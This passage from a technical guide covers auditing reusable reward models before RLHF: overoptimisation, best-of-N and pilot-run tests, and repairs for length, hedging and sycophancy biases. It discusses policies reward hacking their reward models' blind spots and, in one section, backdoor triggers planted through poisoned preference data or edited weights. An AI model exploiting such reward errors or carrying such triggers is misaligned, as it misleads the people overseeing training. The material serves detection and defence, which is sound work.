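The penalty can also fail when a few very rare answers have enormous scoring errors. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the policy's probability to an answer with an error of $M$ adds about $\varepsilon M$ to the average reward and increases the penalty by about $\beta \varepsilon \log(\varepsilon/p)$, where $p$ is the answer's probability under the starting model. If $M$ grows faster than $\log(1/p)$ as answers become rarer, the policy can always gain by writing a few of them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such heavy-tailed errors, some policies receive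 arbitrarily high rewards without being any more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, where large errors become rare quickly enough, loosening the penalty makes the ideal policy more useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring, but the measurements predate the current generation of reward models.

There is also some direct evidence that policies reach these blind spots during ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 answers from their search to a reward model's training data, marked as rejected. Policies trained with the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Correcting the failures should have made little difference if ordinary training never came near them.

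No KL penalty applies when a reward model filters data from the web or a supplier. In that use it resembles the models that rank search results, so *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies the two together. Training against several kinds of attack protected these models more broadly than training against one, which suggests that a single search method will miss some failures.

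An auditor can use the inequality to decide which findings matter for RLHF. If 10,000 answers from the team's policy contain no example of a failure, its rate $p$ is probably below 3 in 10,000, which makes $\log(1/p)$ at least 8.1. With the settings above, a failure that adds less than 4 points to the score is unlikely to become common. One that adds more could still become common if the policy occasionally produces it.

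### Faults planted on purpose

Someone could also create a blind spot deliberately, by altering preference data so that a reward model reverses its judgement whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), reward models kept their accuracy on normal test data even when 10% of their training data was poisoned. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes a fault planted by changing only 1% of the data, and *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier attacks that succeeded with 1% to 5%. For a dataset the size of Skywork's from 2024, 1% is about 800 pairs.

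Someone who redistributes a reward model could also change its weights. HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, edits only the final layer and shifts some preferences while leaving most others intact, so a harmful edit could probably do the same.

Researchers planted the faults in these experiments themselves, and there seems to be no public report of such a fault in a reward model that people download. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists, because ordinary tests would probably miss a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, there is about a 0.2% chance that any of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts contains it. It is hard to guess what a trigger is, but an auditor can easily confirm a suspected one by scoring the same answers with and without it, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows.

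A planted fault can affect a policy only if the trigger appears in the training prompts or in the policy's own answers, and even then the effect may be partial. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO learned the attacker's preference on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but that preference carried over only partly to the answers they generated.

A few precautions take little effort. A team should download the model from its developer's repository and compare the file's checksum with the published one. This detects a substituted file but not poisoned data. During training, the team should also log the prompts and answers with the most extreme scores and have someone read them.

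## Running small optimisation trials before full training

A reward model can pass every test on fixed answers and still overrate the answers that training selects. Suppose its score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, each with a variance of 1. The errors average out over ordinary answers, so a test on fixed answers detects no problem. But the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores about 2.5 points above average, and only half of that lead is quality. The rest is error, because overrated answers are more likely to score highest.

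Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and follow bell curves, a lead in score translates into a lead in quality in the proportion

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Quality falls when harder selection favours answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout its training data, but the policy goes on to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. If the reward model's only flaw were random error, harder selection would always improve quality, though by less than the rise in scores.

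A team can look for this decline with two trials, best-of-N sampling and then a short run of reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-N on the team's own prompts

The team draws about 300 prompts from its planned training set and generates 64 answers to each with its policy, using the same sampling settings as in training. The reward model and an independent judge then score all of the roughly 19,200 answers. An 8B reward model takes about 20 minutes to score them, and the judge usually costs more to run.

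The same 64 answers give results for every smaller N. If the reward model ranks $M$ answers from lowest to highest, the answer at rank $i$ is the best of a random group of $N$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

Averaging the judge's scores with these weights gives the expected quality of best-of-N. Suppose the reward model ranks four answers from worst to best, and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 in that order. The expected quality is 0.50 for N = 1, 0.58 for N = 2, 0.53 for N = 3 and 0.40 for N = 4. It falls after N = 2 because a larger N makes it more likely that the reward model will select the top-ranked answer, which it overrates.

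To plot the results, the team needs a measure of how far each N moves the policy from its starting point. The usual one is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Many papers treat this as the exact distance, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper limit. It is accurate when the policy rarely writes the same answer twice, as with essays. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, such as "yes" and "no", the true distance can never exceed 0.69, however large N becomes. For prompts with very short answers, the team should therefore plot the results against N itself.

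Beirami and colleagues also show that the best-of-N answer beats a fresh answer from the starting policy at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or about 94% for N = 16. This bound is useful when the judge only compares pairs. If the reward model scores its selections above fresh answers 94% of the time but the judge prefers them 60% of the time, much of the apparent gain is error.

### Overoptimisation curves

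The plot should show the reward model's scores and the judge's scores as two curves, with the square root of KL on the horizontal axis. For each set of scores, the team subtracts the starting policy's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores, so that both curves start at zero on a common scale. Some gap between the curves is normal, as explained above. The warning sign is the judge's curve flattening or falling while the reward model's keeps rising.

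Gao and colleagues introduced these curves in their modern form. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure quality. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold score followed

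$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later loss. The best-of-N formula peaks at $d = a/2b$. It was chosen using values of N up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The table applies the formula with illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| N | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
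| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, a team that stopped at N = 64 would see the judge's curve almost stop rising but would miss the decline that follows. The reward model's own score tends to grow roughly in proportion to $d$, so it would still rise by about a third between N = 16 and N = 64. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on the judge's average is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish a slow rise from a flat curve. A team that sees the judge's curve level off should add prompts and samples before drawing a conclusion.

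In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline in quality. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe result at a KL of 3 in best-of-N is a poor guide to the effect of the same KL in PPO.

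*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether retraining the reward model on fresh preferences prevents overoptimisation. In a policy with only 410 million parameters, overoptimisation shrank over four rounds but did not disappear. Anyone who keeps a downloaded reward model fixed doesn't get even this partial benefit.

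The largest addition concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and N up to 8,192. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ \mathrm{KL})},$$

where $M$ is now the number of preference pairs behind the reward model. Beyond a KL of about $\ln M$, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on and risks exploiting errors. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak protection. Going from the 80,000 pairs of Skywork's 2024 data to the 26 million behind Skywork-Reward-V2 would raise the ceiling by only about 23%. The full result also depends on how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt, which a borrower can't easily measure, so $\ln M$ is not a safe limit to copy into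 a training script. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the rule with human preferences or actual policy training.

These gold models are all reward models themselves. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be correlated, and that their own experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

### How an attribute can spread although the reward model dislikes it

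Best-of-N trials can also reveal habits that paired tests miss. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to write good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI", whatever the topic, and answers without the word that were mostly unhelpful or harmful. They then tested four public reward models unconnected to this policy.

In the first test, each of the four reward models scored 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. All four usually gave the higher score to the answer without it. In the second test, they scored the policy's own answers during best-of-N sampling.

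| Reward model | Keyword version preferred in matched pairs | Average score in best-of-N, with keyword | Average score in best-of-N, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| Llama-SARM-4B | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

With all of these reward models, the keyword became more common as N grew. This is compatible with the matched-pair result because quality is held constant in the matched pairs but varies among the policy's own answers. In the matched pairs, the keyword lowered the Skywork model's score by about 4.5 points. Among the policy's answers, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher because they were much better in other ways. Selection is based on the total score, so it favoured the keyword along with the quality.

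A reward model can make an attribute more common without favouring it if the policy's answers with that attribute are better for other reasons, so the effect depends on both the policy and the reward model. When Hahm and colleagues used Llama-SARM-4B to select answers from an ordinary Qwen3-4B policy, the share of selected answers containing the keyword fell from 15.6% to 13.4% as N rose from 4 to 16.

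The quality gap in the main experiment was extreme, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in normal training. A smaller gap also had an effect, though they tested this with reward models trained on the policy's own answers. Best-of-16 raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better than answers without it, but the share did not rise when the two were about equally good.

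An auditor can check for such links with the answers already collected. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes how to compare a current reward model with a candidate replacement. The method takes about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and calculates, within each prompt, the covariance between a behaviour and the difference in the two models' scores. A positive average across prompts means the replacement would push the policy towards that behaviour. Repeating the calculation with a stronger judge's ratings predicts whether quality would rise or fall.

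With only one reward model, the auditor can use its score instead of the difference. The formula for the ideal policy then implies that a small amount of training changes an attribute's frequency by about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{attribute},\, r)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose 20% of answers have an attribute, and they score 0.05 higher than the others after normalisation. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.008$, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the attribute's frequency should rise by about 16 percentage points. If the covariance is positive but the bias strength from matched pairs is zero or negative, the cause is probably how the policy writes, and training with another good reward model may well make the attribute more common too. The team should then repair the policy before training, for example by adding good answers without the attribute.

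### Measuring the spread of scores

A best-of-N trial depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so it can't detect scores that are too close together. Razin and colleagues proved that such scores slow policy training even if the ranking is perfect. In their experiments, they used ArmoRM as the true measure of quality and compressed its scores to make a reward model with the same ranking but little variance. Five ordinary reward models had three to six times as much variance, but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Over the same number of training steps, the perfectly accurate model raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did.

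To measure the variance, the team samples several answers to each prompt from the untrained policy and scores them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 16 answers per prompt at the same temperature as in training. The team normalises the scores, calculates the variance for each prompt and averages the results. Suppose two reward models give these normalised scores to four answers:

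| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.67 |
| Reward model B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.07 |

Both models rank the answers identically, so they would score the same on any accuracy benchmark. Model B's variance is one twenty-fifth of Model A's, so the lower bound on its training time is about 2.9 times as high. As in the length test, pooling answers to different prompts would be misleading, because the variance would then include differences between prompts, which the policy can't learn from.

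High variance does not guarantee quality. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best choice differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. In their main experiment, after one pass through the data, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only a few reward models, but they support checking both variance and accuracy. With GRPO, the danger of low variance is instead that the algorithm magnifies tiny differences in reward.

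### Designing a PPO or GRPO pilot

A reward model that does well in best-of-N still needs a pilot, because best-of-N doesn't test how it scores the new kinds of answer that reinforcement learning produces. In Malik and colleagues' experiments for RewardBench 2, the reward models that did best at best-of-16 gave some of the weakest results in PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared reward models trained in different ways and found three that performed similarly in best-of-N. When these were used in PPO, results for two of them quickly got worse through reward hacking.

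The pilot should use the algorithm, prompts and score normalisation planned for the full run. Its length is harder to choose, because a short pilot could easily end before any problem appears. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a pilot one-fifth as long as the full run would reach only about 4% of the full run's KL.

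A team can run one pilot with the planned KL penalty and a second with a much weaker one, which can reach a higher KL in the same time, and continue the second until it passes the KL expected in the full run. Gao and colleagues found that quality depended on the KL the policy had reached, whatever the penalty, and that a penalty worked much like stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Results vary between runs (Wolf and colleagues repeated most of theirs eight times), so it is worth repeating a surprising result at least once with a different random seed.

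At regular intervals, the team saves a checkpoint and records the following on prompts that the pilot doesn't train on:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reward score and KL | KL keeps growing after the score has levelled off |
| Independent judge's win rate against the starting policy | Falls while the reward score rises |
| Frequency of each habit found in the audit, by type of prompt | Rises steadily, even if the win rate improves |
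| Variance of scores within prompts | Drops towards zero |
| Mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety tests | Any loss larger than the team has agreed to accept |
| The 50 highest-scoring answers | A reader finds text that no user would want |

Habits need their own row because an overall measure, such as a curve of average quality, can hide them. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies, describes cases where task success rose while one specific failure became more common. The ability tests matter for a similar reason, since even the better judge in *R-Align* made its policy worse at mathematics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends adversarial prompts and calibration checks, which test whether the policy's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The covariances from the best-of-N trial also need to be recalculated at each checkpoint,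 because they describe only the policy that wrote the answers.

Before the pilot begins, the team should decide what results would end it. For example, the judge could compare each new checkpoint with the best one so far on 500 prompts. A win rate below about 45% is unlikely to be due to chance, and two such results in a row are a good reason to stop. The run should also end if a test score falls below its agreed limit or a habit rises above its limit. The pilot with the weaker penalty is worth running slightly past the peak to confirm where the peak was. The team can then use the KL at the peak as a provisional ceiling for the full run.

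### Keeping the final judge independent

A judge that shares the reward model's errors will overrate the answers that exploit them. In the example at the start of this section, the best of 16 answers led by 2.5 points in score and 1.25 in quality. If the judge shares half of the variance of the reward model's error and has no other faults, it will measure a lead of about 1.9, which is 50% more than the true lead in quality. If the shared error grows as training continues, the judge's scores can keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

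The final judge should therefore have a different base model from the reward model and should not have helped produce its training data. ArmoRM would be a poor judge of a policy trained with Skywork's 2024 reward models, because it supplied most of their labels. GPT-4 and closely related models are poor choices if the reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings. A judge from the policy's own model family may favour the policy's style. Since developers rarely publish full details of their training data, the team should also test the judge on the attributes that the audit flagged. Hahm and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, which chose the version without the keyword in 79.4% of matched pairs.

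An independent judge becomes less reliable once the team has used it to choose a checkpoint, because selection partly favours checkpoints that the judge happened to overrate. The final comparison therefore needs new prompts and preferably human judges. With 400 human comparisons between the chosen checkpoint and the starting policy, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, but not a 53% win rate.

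## Deciding whether to reject, repair or use the model

An audit can produce dozens of findings, and a team should rank them by more than bias strength. The ranking should consider how much each attribute raises the score, how often the policy already produces it, and how much harm it would do if it spread.

The formula for the ideal policy combines the first two into a predicted frequency. The team can express harm as the highest frequency it would accept. It should write these limits down before it sees the predictions, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose a limit that its favourite candidate meets.

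### Four findings from an invented audit

Everything in this example is invented. A team plans to train an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The team normalises the scores and sets $\beta$ to 0.05, and each bias strength has a margin of error of 0.05.

| Finding | Extra score | Share of answers now | Predicted share (range) | Highest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 30% | 76% (54–90%) | 95% |
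| Necessary caveat left out | 0.06 | 20% | 45% (23–69%) | 25% |
| Citation of a source that doesn't exist | 0.15 | 0.5% | 9% (4–22%) | 1% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.25 | 0.0001% | 0.015% (0.005–0.04%) | 0.1% |

The made-up citations are the first priority, because they could mislead a patient and their whole predicted range is above the limit. Triple spaces matter least, even though they earn the largest bonus. Lists would become the normal format, which this team accepts.

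The missing caveats need more measurement because the range runs from just below the limit to far above it. With four times as many pairs and the same estimate, the range would narrow to 33–58%, which is entirely above the limit and would confirm the problem.

The limit also sets a target for a repair. A rise in made-up citations from 0.5% to 1% doubles their odds, and a bonus of $0.05 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.035$ is enough to cause it, so a repair has to cut the bonus from 0.15 to 0.035 or less. If the covariances from the best-of-N trial predict a larger rise than these matched-pair figures do, the team should plan for the larger rise.

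A team can use the model as it is if every prediction is within its limit and the pilot run agrees. It should reject the model if the model can't tell good answers from bad ones, or if a serious finding stays above its limit after repair. It may also reject the model if auditing another downloaded candidate would take less work than repairing this one. Sometimes the team can avoid a repair by putting the model to a less demanding use, such as best-of-4 sampling. Made-up citations could then reach at most 2% of answers, even if the reward model selected one whenever it could. That is still too many for this team, so it would have to try a repair.

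### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues tested a repair that needs no retraining. It assumes that the reward model represents an attribute, such as length, roughly as one direction in its internal activations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect two sets of answers that differ in the attribute. For length, Fein and colleagues used verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems.
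2. Run the reward model on each answer and record its activations at the last token, just before the scoring layer.
3. Average the activations of each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the probe, $p$.
4. For each new answer with activations $h$, subtract the part that lies along the probe:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

5. Pass $h'$ to the scoring layer instead of $h$.

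With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction removes the whole component along $p$. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If verbose answers average (5, 1) and concise ones average (2, 1), the difference is (3, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives $p$ = (1, 0). If the scoring layer has weights (0.5, 1), a long answer at (4, 2) scores 4 and a short one at (1, 2) scores 2.5. After the repair, both become (0, 2) and score 2. To remove several biases, the auditor first makes the probes perpendicular to one another so that no component is subtracted twice.

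A reward model may still deserve rejection after it has been repaired. Removing the length probe from the old DeBERTa model lowered the pooled correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Across all five models, average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose correct solutions dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it had been choosing by length alone.

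The repair was more useful for Ai2's model, which penalises verbosity. Its accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones barely changed. The pooled correlation with length also rose, from 0.369 to 0.441, as expected after removing a penalty on long answers. The outcome was worse on open-ended prompts. Fein and colleagues made a new probe from AlpacaEval answers and used each model to select from 64 candidates. The repaired Ai2 model's selections won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the original model's. The other four models' selections improved, winning 51.5% to 54.4%.

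Removing a probe for hedging reduced the average penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. When a reward model could identify the correct answer, it still usually scored the plain version higher than the hedged one, as it should.

The strength $\alpha$ needs tuning for each model. In the test of stated confidence levels, removing the full component raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based model in the same series.

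### Why sycophancy resisted the repair

The same method failed on sycophancy because the direction for agreeing with the user also carries useful agreement. On mixed reasoning questions, it reduced the rate at which Skywork's Llama-based model followed wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%. But it also reduced how often a right suggestion corrected a choice that would otherwise have been wrong, from 35.9% to 16.0%. In mathematics, the repair increased the rate at which Ai2's model followed wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced the rate at which right suggestions corrected it from 96.3% to 27.6%.

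An auditor can predict such a failure by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Fein and colleagues scored these classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers separating verbose from concise answers scored 0.84 to 1.00. Removing one direction lowered this to between 0.51 and 0.77, so the model represents length mostly along a single direction. Classifiers separating agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any removal, so there was no clear direction for harmful agreement alone.

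Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement during training instead. They look for the policy closest to the one training would otherwise produce that is no more sycophantic than the starting policy. The ideal-policy formula gives the size of the penalty. If training would multiply the odds of agreement by 5.6 at $\beta = 0.5$, as in the earlier example of rare high scores, subtracting $0.5 \times \ln 5.6 \approx 0.86$ from the reward of every agreeing answer cancels the increase. The team needs a classifier that recognises agreement, and should apply the penalty only where the user is wrong, because otherwise the penalty will also discourage useful agreement.

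### Editing the scoring layer

If a reward model's scoring layer is linear, removing $p$ from the activations has the same effect as removing it once from the layer's weights $w$:

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The team can save the edited weights and run the model as before. HARVE and BiasReducer both edit this layer but find their directions differently.

For HARVE, Liu and colleagues used only training pairs on which the reward model had preferred the bad answer. For each of the model's three or four weakest legal and compliance categories, they averaged the difference in activations between the two answers, then removed the resulting directions together. On held-out pairs from their RewardHackBench, they report an average gain of 21.1 points in the targeted categories, although their results for the eight individual models average 24. Fine-tuning on the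 same examples produced a gain of about 7 points.

The paper's results also show small losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points in the untargeted categories for three of the eight models, although its text states that all eight improved. Losses on some individual skills were larger; for example, GRM-Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on hard mathematics pairs fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

The edits were also stronger than plain removal, with $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.5. An $\alpha$ of 1 removes a direction's effect on the score, and a larger value reverses that effect. At 2.5, the setting for RM-Mistral-7B, the direction lowers the score one and a half times as strongly as it used to raise it.

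Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, describe a method that chooses which biases to correct for each set of answers. They trained a small network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to represent seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, they chose the edit that changed scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new set of answers, the method selects the attributes that most affect the scores. This step needs no labels, and using 200 answers per subset led to the same choice as using the full set in 97% of trials.

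Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of Chatbot Arena votes where style conflicts with preference, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Even after the largest gain, average accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes was only about chance, at 50.8%, up from 32.8%.

Models that overcorrect for style also tend to do well on the first two tests, because the better answer is usually the one with the less attractive style. Shinoda and colleagues show that a published length correction raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 49.8% to 80.1%. On the easy part, where the better answer is also the more stylish one, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and the overall score didn't change. An auditor should always report accuracy on both parts, because a gain on the hard part alone can be misleading.

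BiasReducer has better evidence from policy training. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train one policy with the original RM-Mistral-7B and another with the edited version, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the policies' answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
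| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Policies trained with the edited reward model gave shorter and less sycophantic responses, with no loss of judged quality. But this model, RM-Mistral-7B, had improved more than the other four reward models on two of the three benchmarks, so the result may be close to the best case.

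### Changing neurons during scoring

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the network. They use 500 preference pairs from RewardBench to find neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, words copied from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the model scores a new answer, they replace the activity of each of these neurons with its median. This affects fewer than 2% of neurons but requires code that changes the activations on every run.

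The test of the method used two reward models to label answers for DPO, before and after the repair. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9% for GRM-gemma2-2B and from 37.8% to 39.5% for FsfairX. Reduced length bias probably doesn't explain the second gain, because FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63.2% of labelled pairs before the repair and 63.4% after it. The repair changed only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, which may have been too few to reduce the bias.

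### Changing how training uses the scores

A team with access only to scores can limit how much reward any answer earns. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, usually written by the starting policy, and apply the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The result is always between 0 and 1, and rises more slowly the further the policy's answer is ahead. In the PPO experiment that had collapsed with plain rewards, the policy trained this way won 70.8% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting point, compared with 0.1% for plain PPO. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 achieved 67.0%, so most of the benefit probably comes from limiting the range. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO and little improvement in the best checkpoint of a run. The method mainly gives a team more time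 to stop training before quality falls.

This repair doesn't remove any bias, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A bonus of 0.1 still adds 0.025 when the answer and the reference score the same. But the limit rules out the most extreme failures. No answer's reward can exceed another's by more than 1, so with $\beta = 0.05$ its odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^{20}$, far too little to make gibberish common. The method also depends on the scale of the scores. The better and worse answers in RewardBench 2 differ by about 20 points on average for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which would push most rewards close to 0 or 1. A team using that model should scale down its scores first. Fu and colleagues trained their own reward models, so they didn't have this problem.

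Combining reward models can dilute a bias that only one of them has. For example, averaging two normalised scores halves it. Fu and colleagues tested a related approach, averaging the weights of five reward models trained from the same base, and the resulting policy won 60.7% of length-adjusted comparisons. Someone reusing a single checkpoint can't average weights and would have to average the scores of different downloaded models instead. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove errors that the models shared.

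Retraining from the published recipe, which Malik and colleagues recommend for PPO, also lets a team remove the pairs that taught a bias, but its effect on a particular bias is hard to predict. In the BiasReducer experiments, the better of two fine-tuning methods gained only 4 to 5 points on each benchmark.

| Repair | Access needed | Side effects to check | Tested in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
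| Probe removal | Weights and a few hundred labelled examples | Worse choices on open-ended prompts for one of five models | No, only in best-of-64 |
| HARVE | Weights and pairs the model gets wrong | Reversed preferences, losses in other categories | No |
| BiasReducer | Weights, preference pairs and rewrites | Overcorrection of style | GRPO, with one reward model |
| Neuron intervention | Weights and control of each scoring run | Lower accuracy where the better answer has fewer paragraphs | DPO |
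| Bounded reward | Scores and reference answers | Differences between good answers shrink | PPO and GRPO |
| Combined reward models | Several models with different errors | More computation per answer, shared errors remain | PPO, with averaged weights |
| Retraining from the recipe | Data and settings | New preferences from the base model | PPO |

A suitable repair for the hypothetical team's problem with made-up citations is to edit the scoring layer, using pairs of responses in which one cites real sources and the other cites invented ones. Bounding the reward would also be sensible, since it needs no further access.

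### Why a repaired model needs the whole audit again

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. As intended, the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy.

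This is probably because caveats take up words. A policy trained to be brief can drop them, and the reward model already scored answers without them higher. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias redirects training towards an attribute correlated with it.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it didn't measurably do so in the GRPO experiment.

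Repeating the original paired test can't distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three can give identical results on a fixed set of answers, because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. None of the 30 papers on bias repairs that they surveyed reported enough to tell these outcomes apart.

The team should repeat the full set of paired tests on the repaired model, then run best-of-N sampling and a short pilot training run with both the original and the repaired version. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness for two starting policies from different lineages. A team that will train only one policy can reasonably test only that one, but will need to repeat the test if it changes the policy.

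After a repair, the team also needs to measure the spread of the scores again. Removing the hedging probe from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B shrank the average gap between better and worse RewardBench 2 answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. Dividing the new scores by the old standard deviation would be like making $\beta$ almost four times as large, and the repair could appear to have fixed biases that training was only picking up more slowly.

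### What to write in the audit record

The record should let someone outside the team repeat the audit and tell which decisions the team made before it saw the results. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Checksums of the original and edited weights, chat template, software version, starting policy |
| Planned use | PPO with $\beta = 0.05$, scores divided by 10, 20,000 medicine questions |
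| Prompts | 1,000 questions drawn from the training set, with the random seed and the share of each type |
| Tests | 12 attributes, 400 pairs each from two rewriters, exact instructions, judge's name and version |
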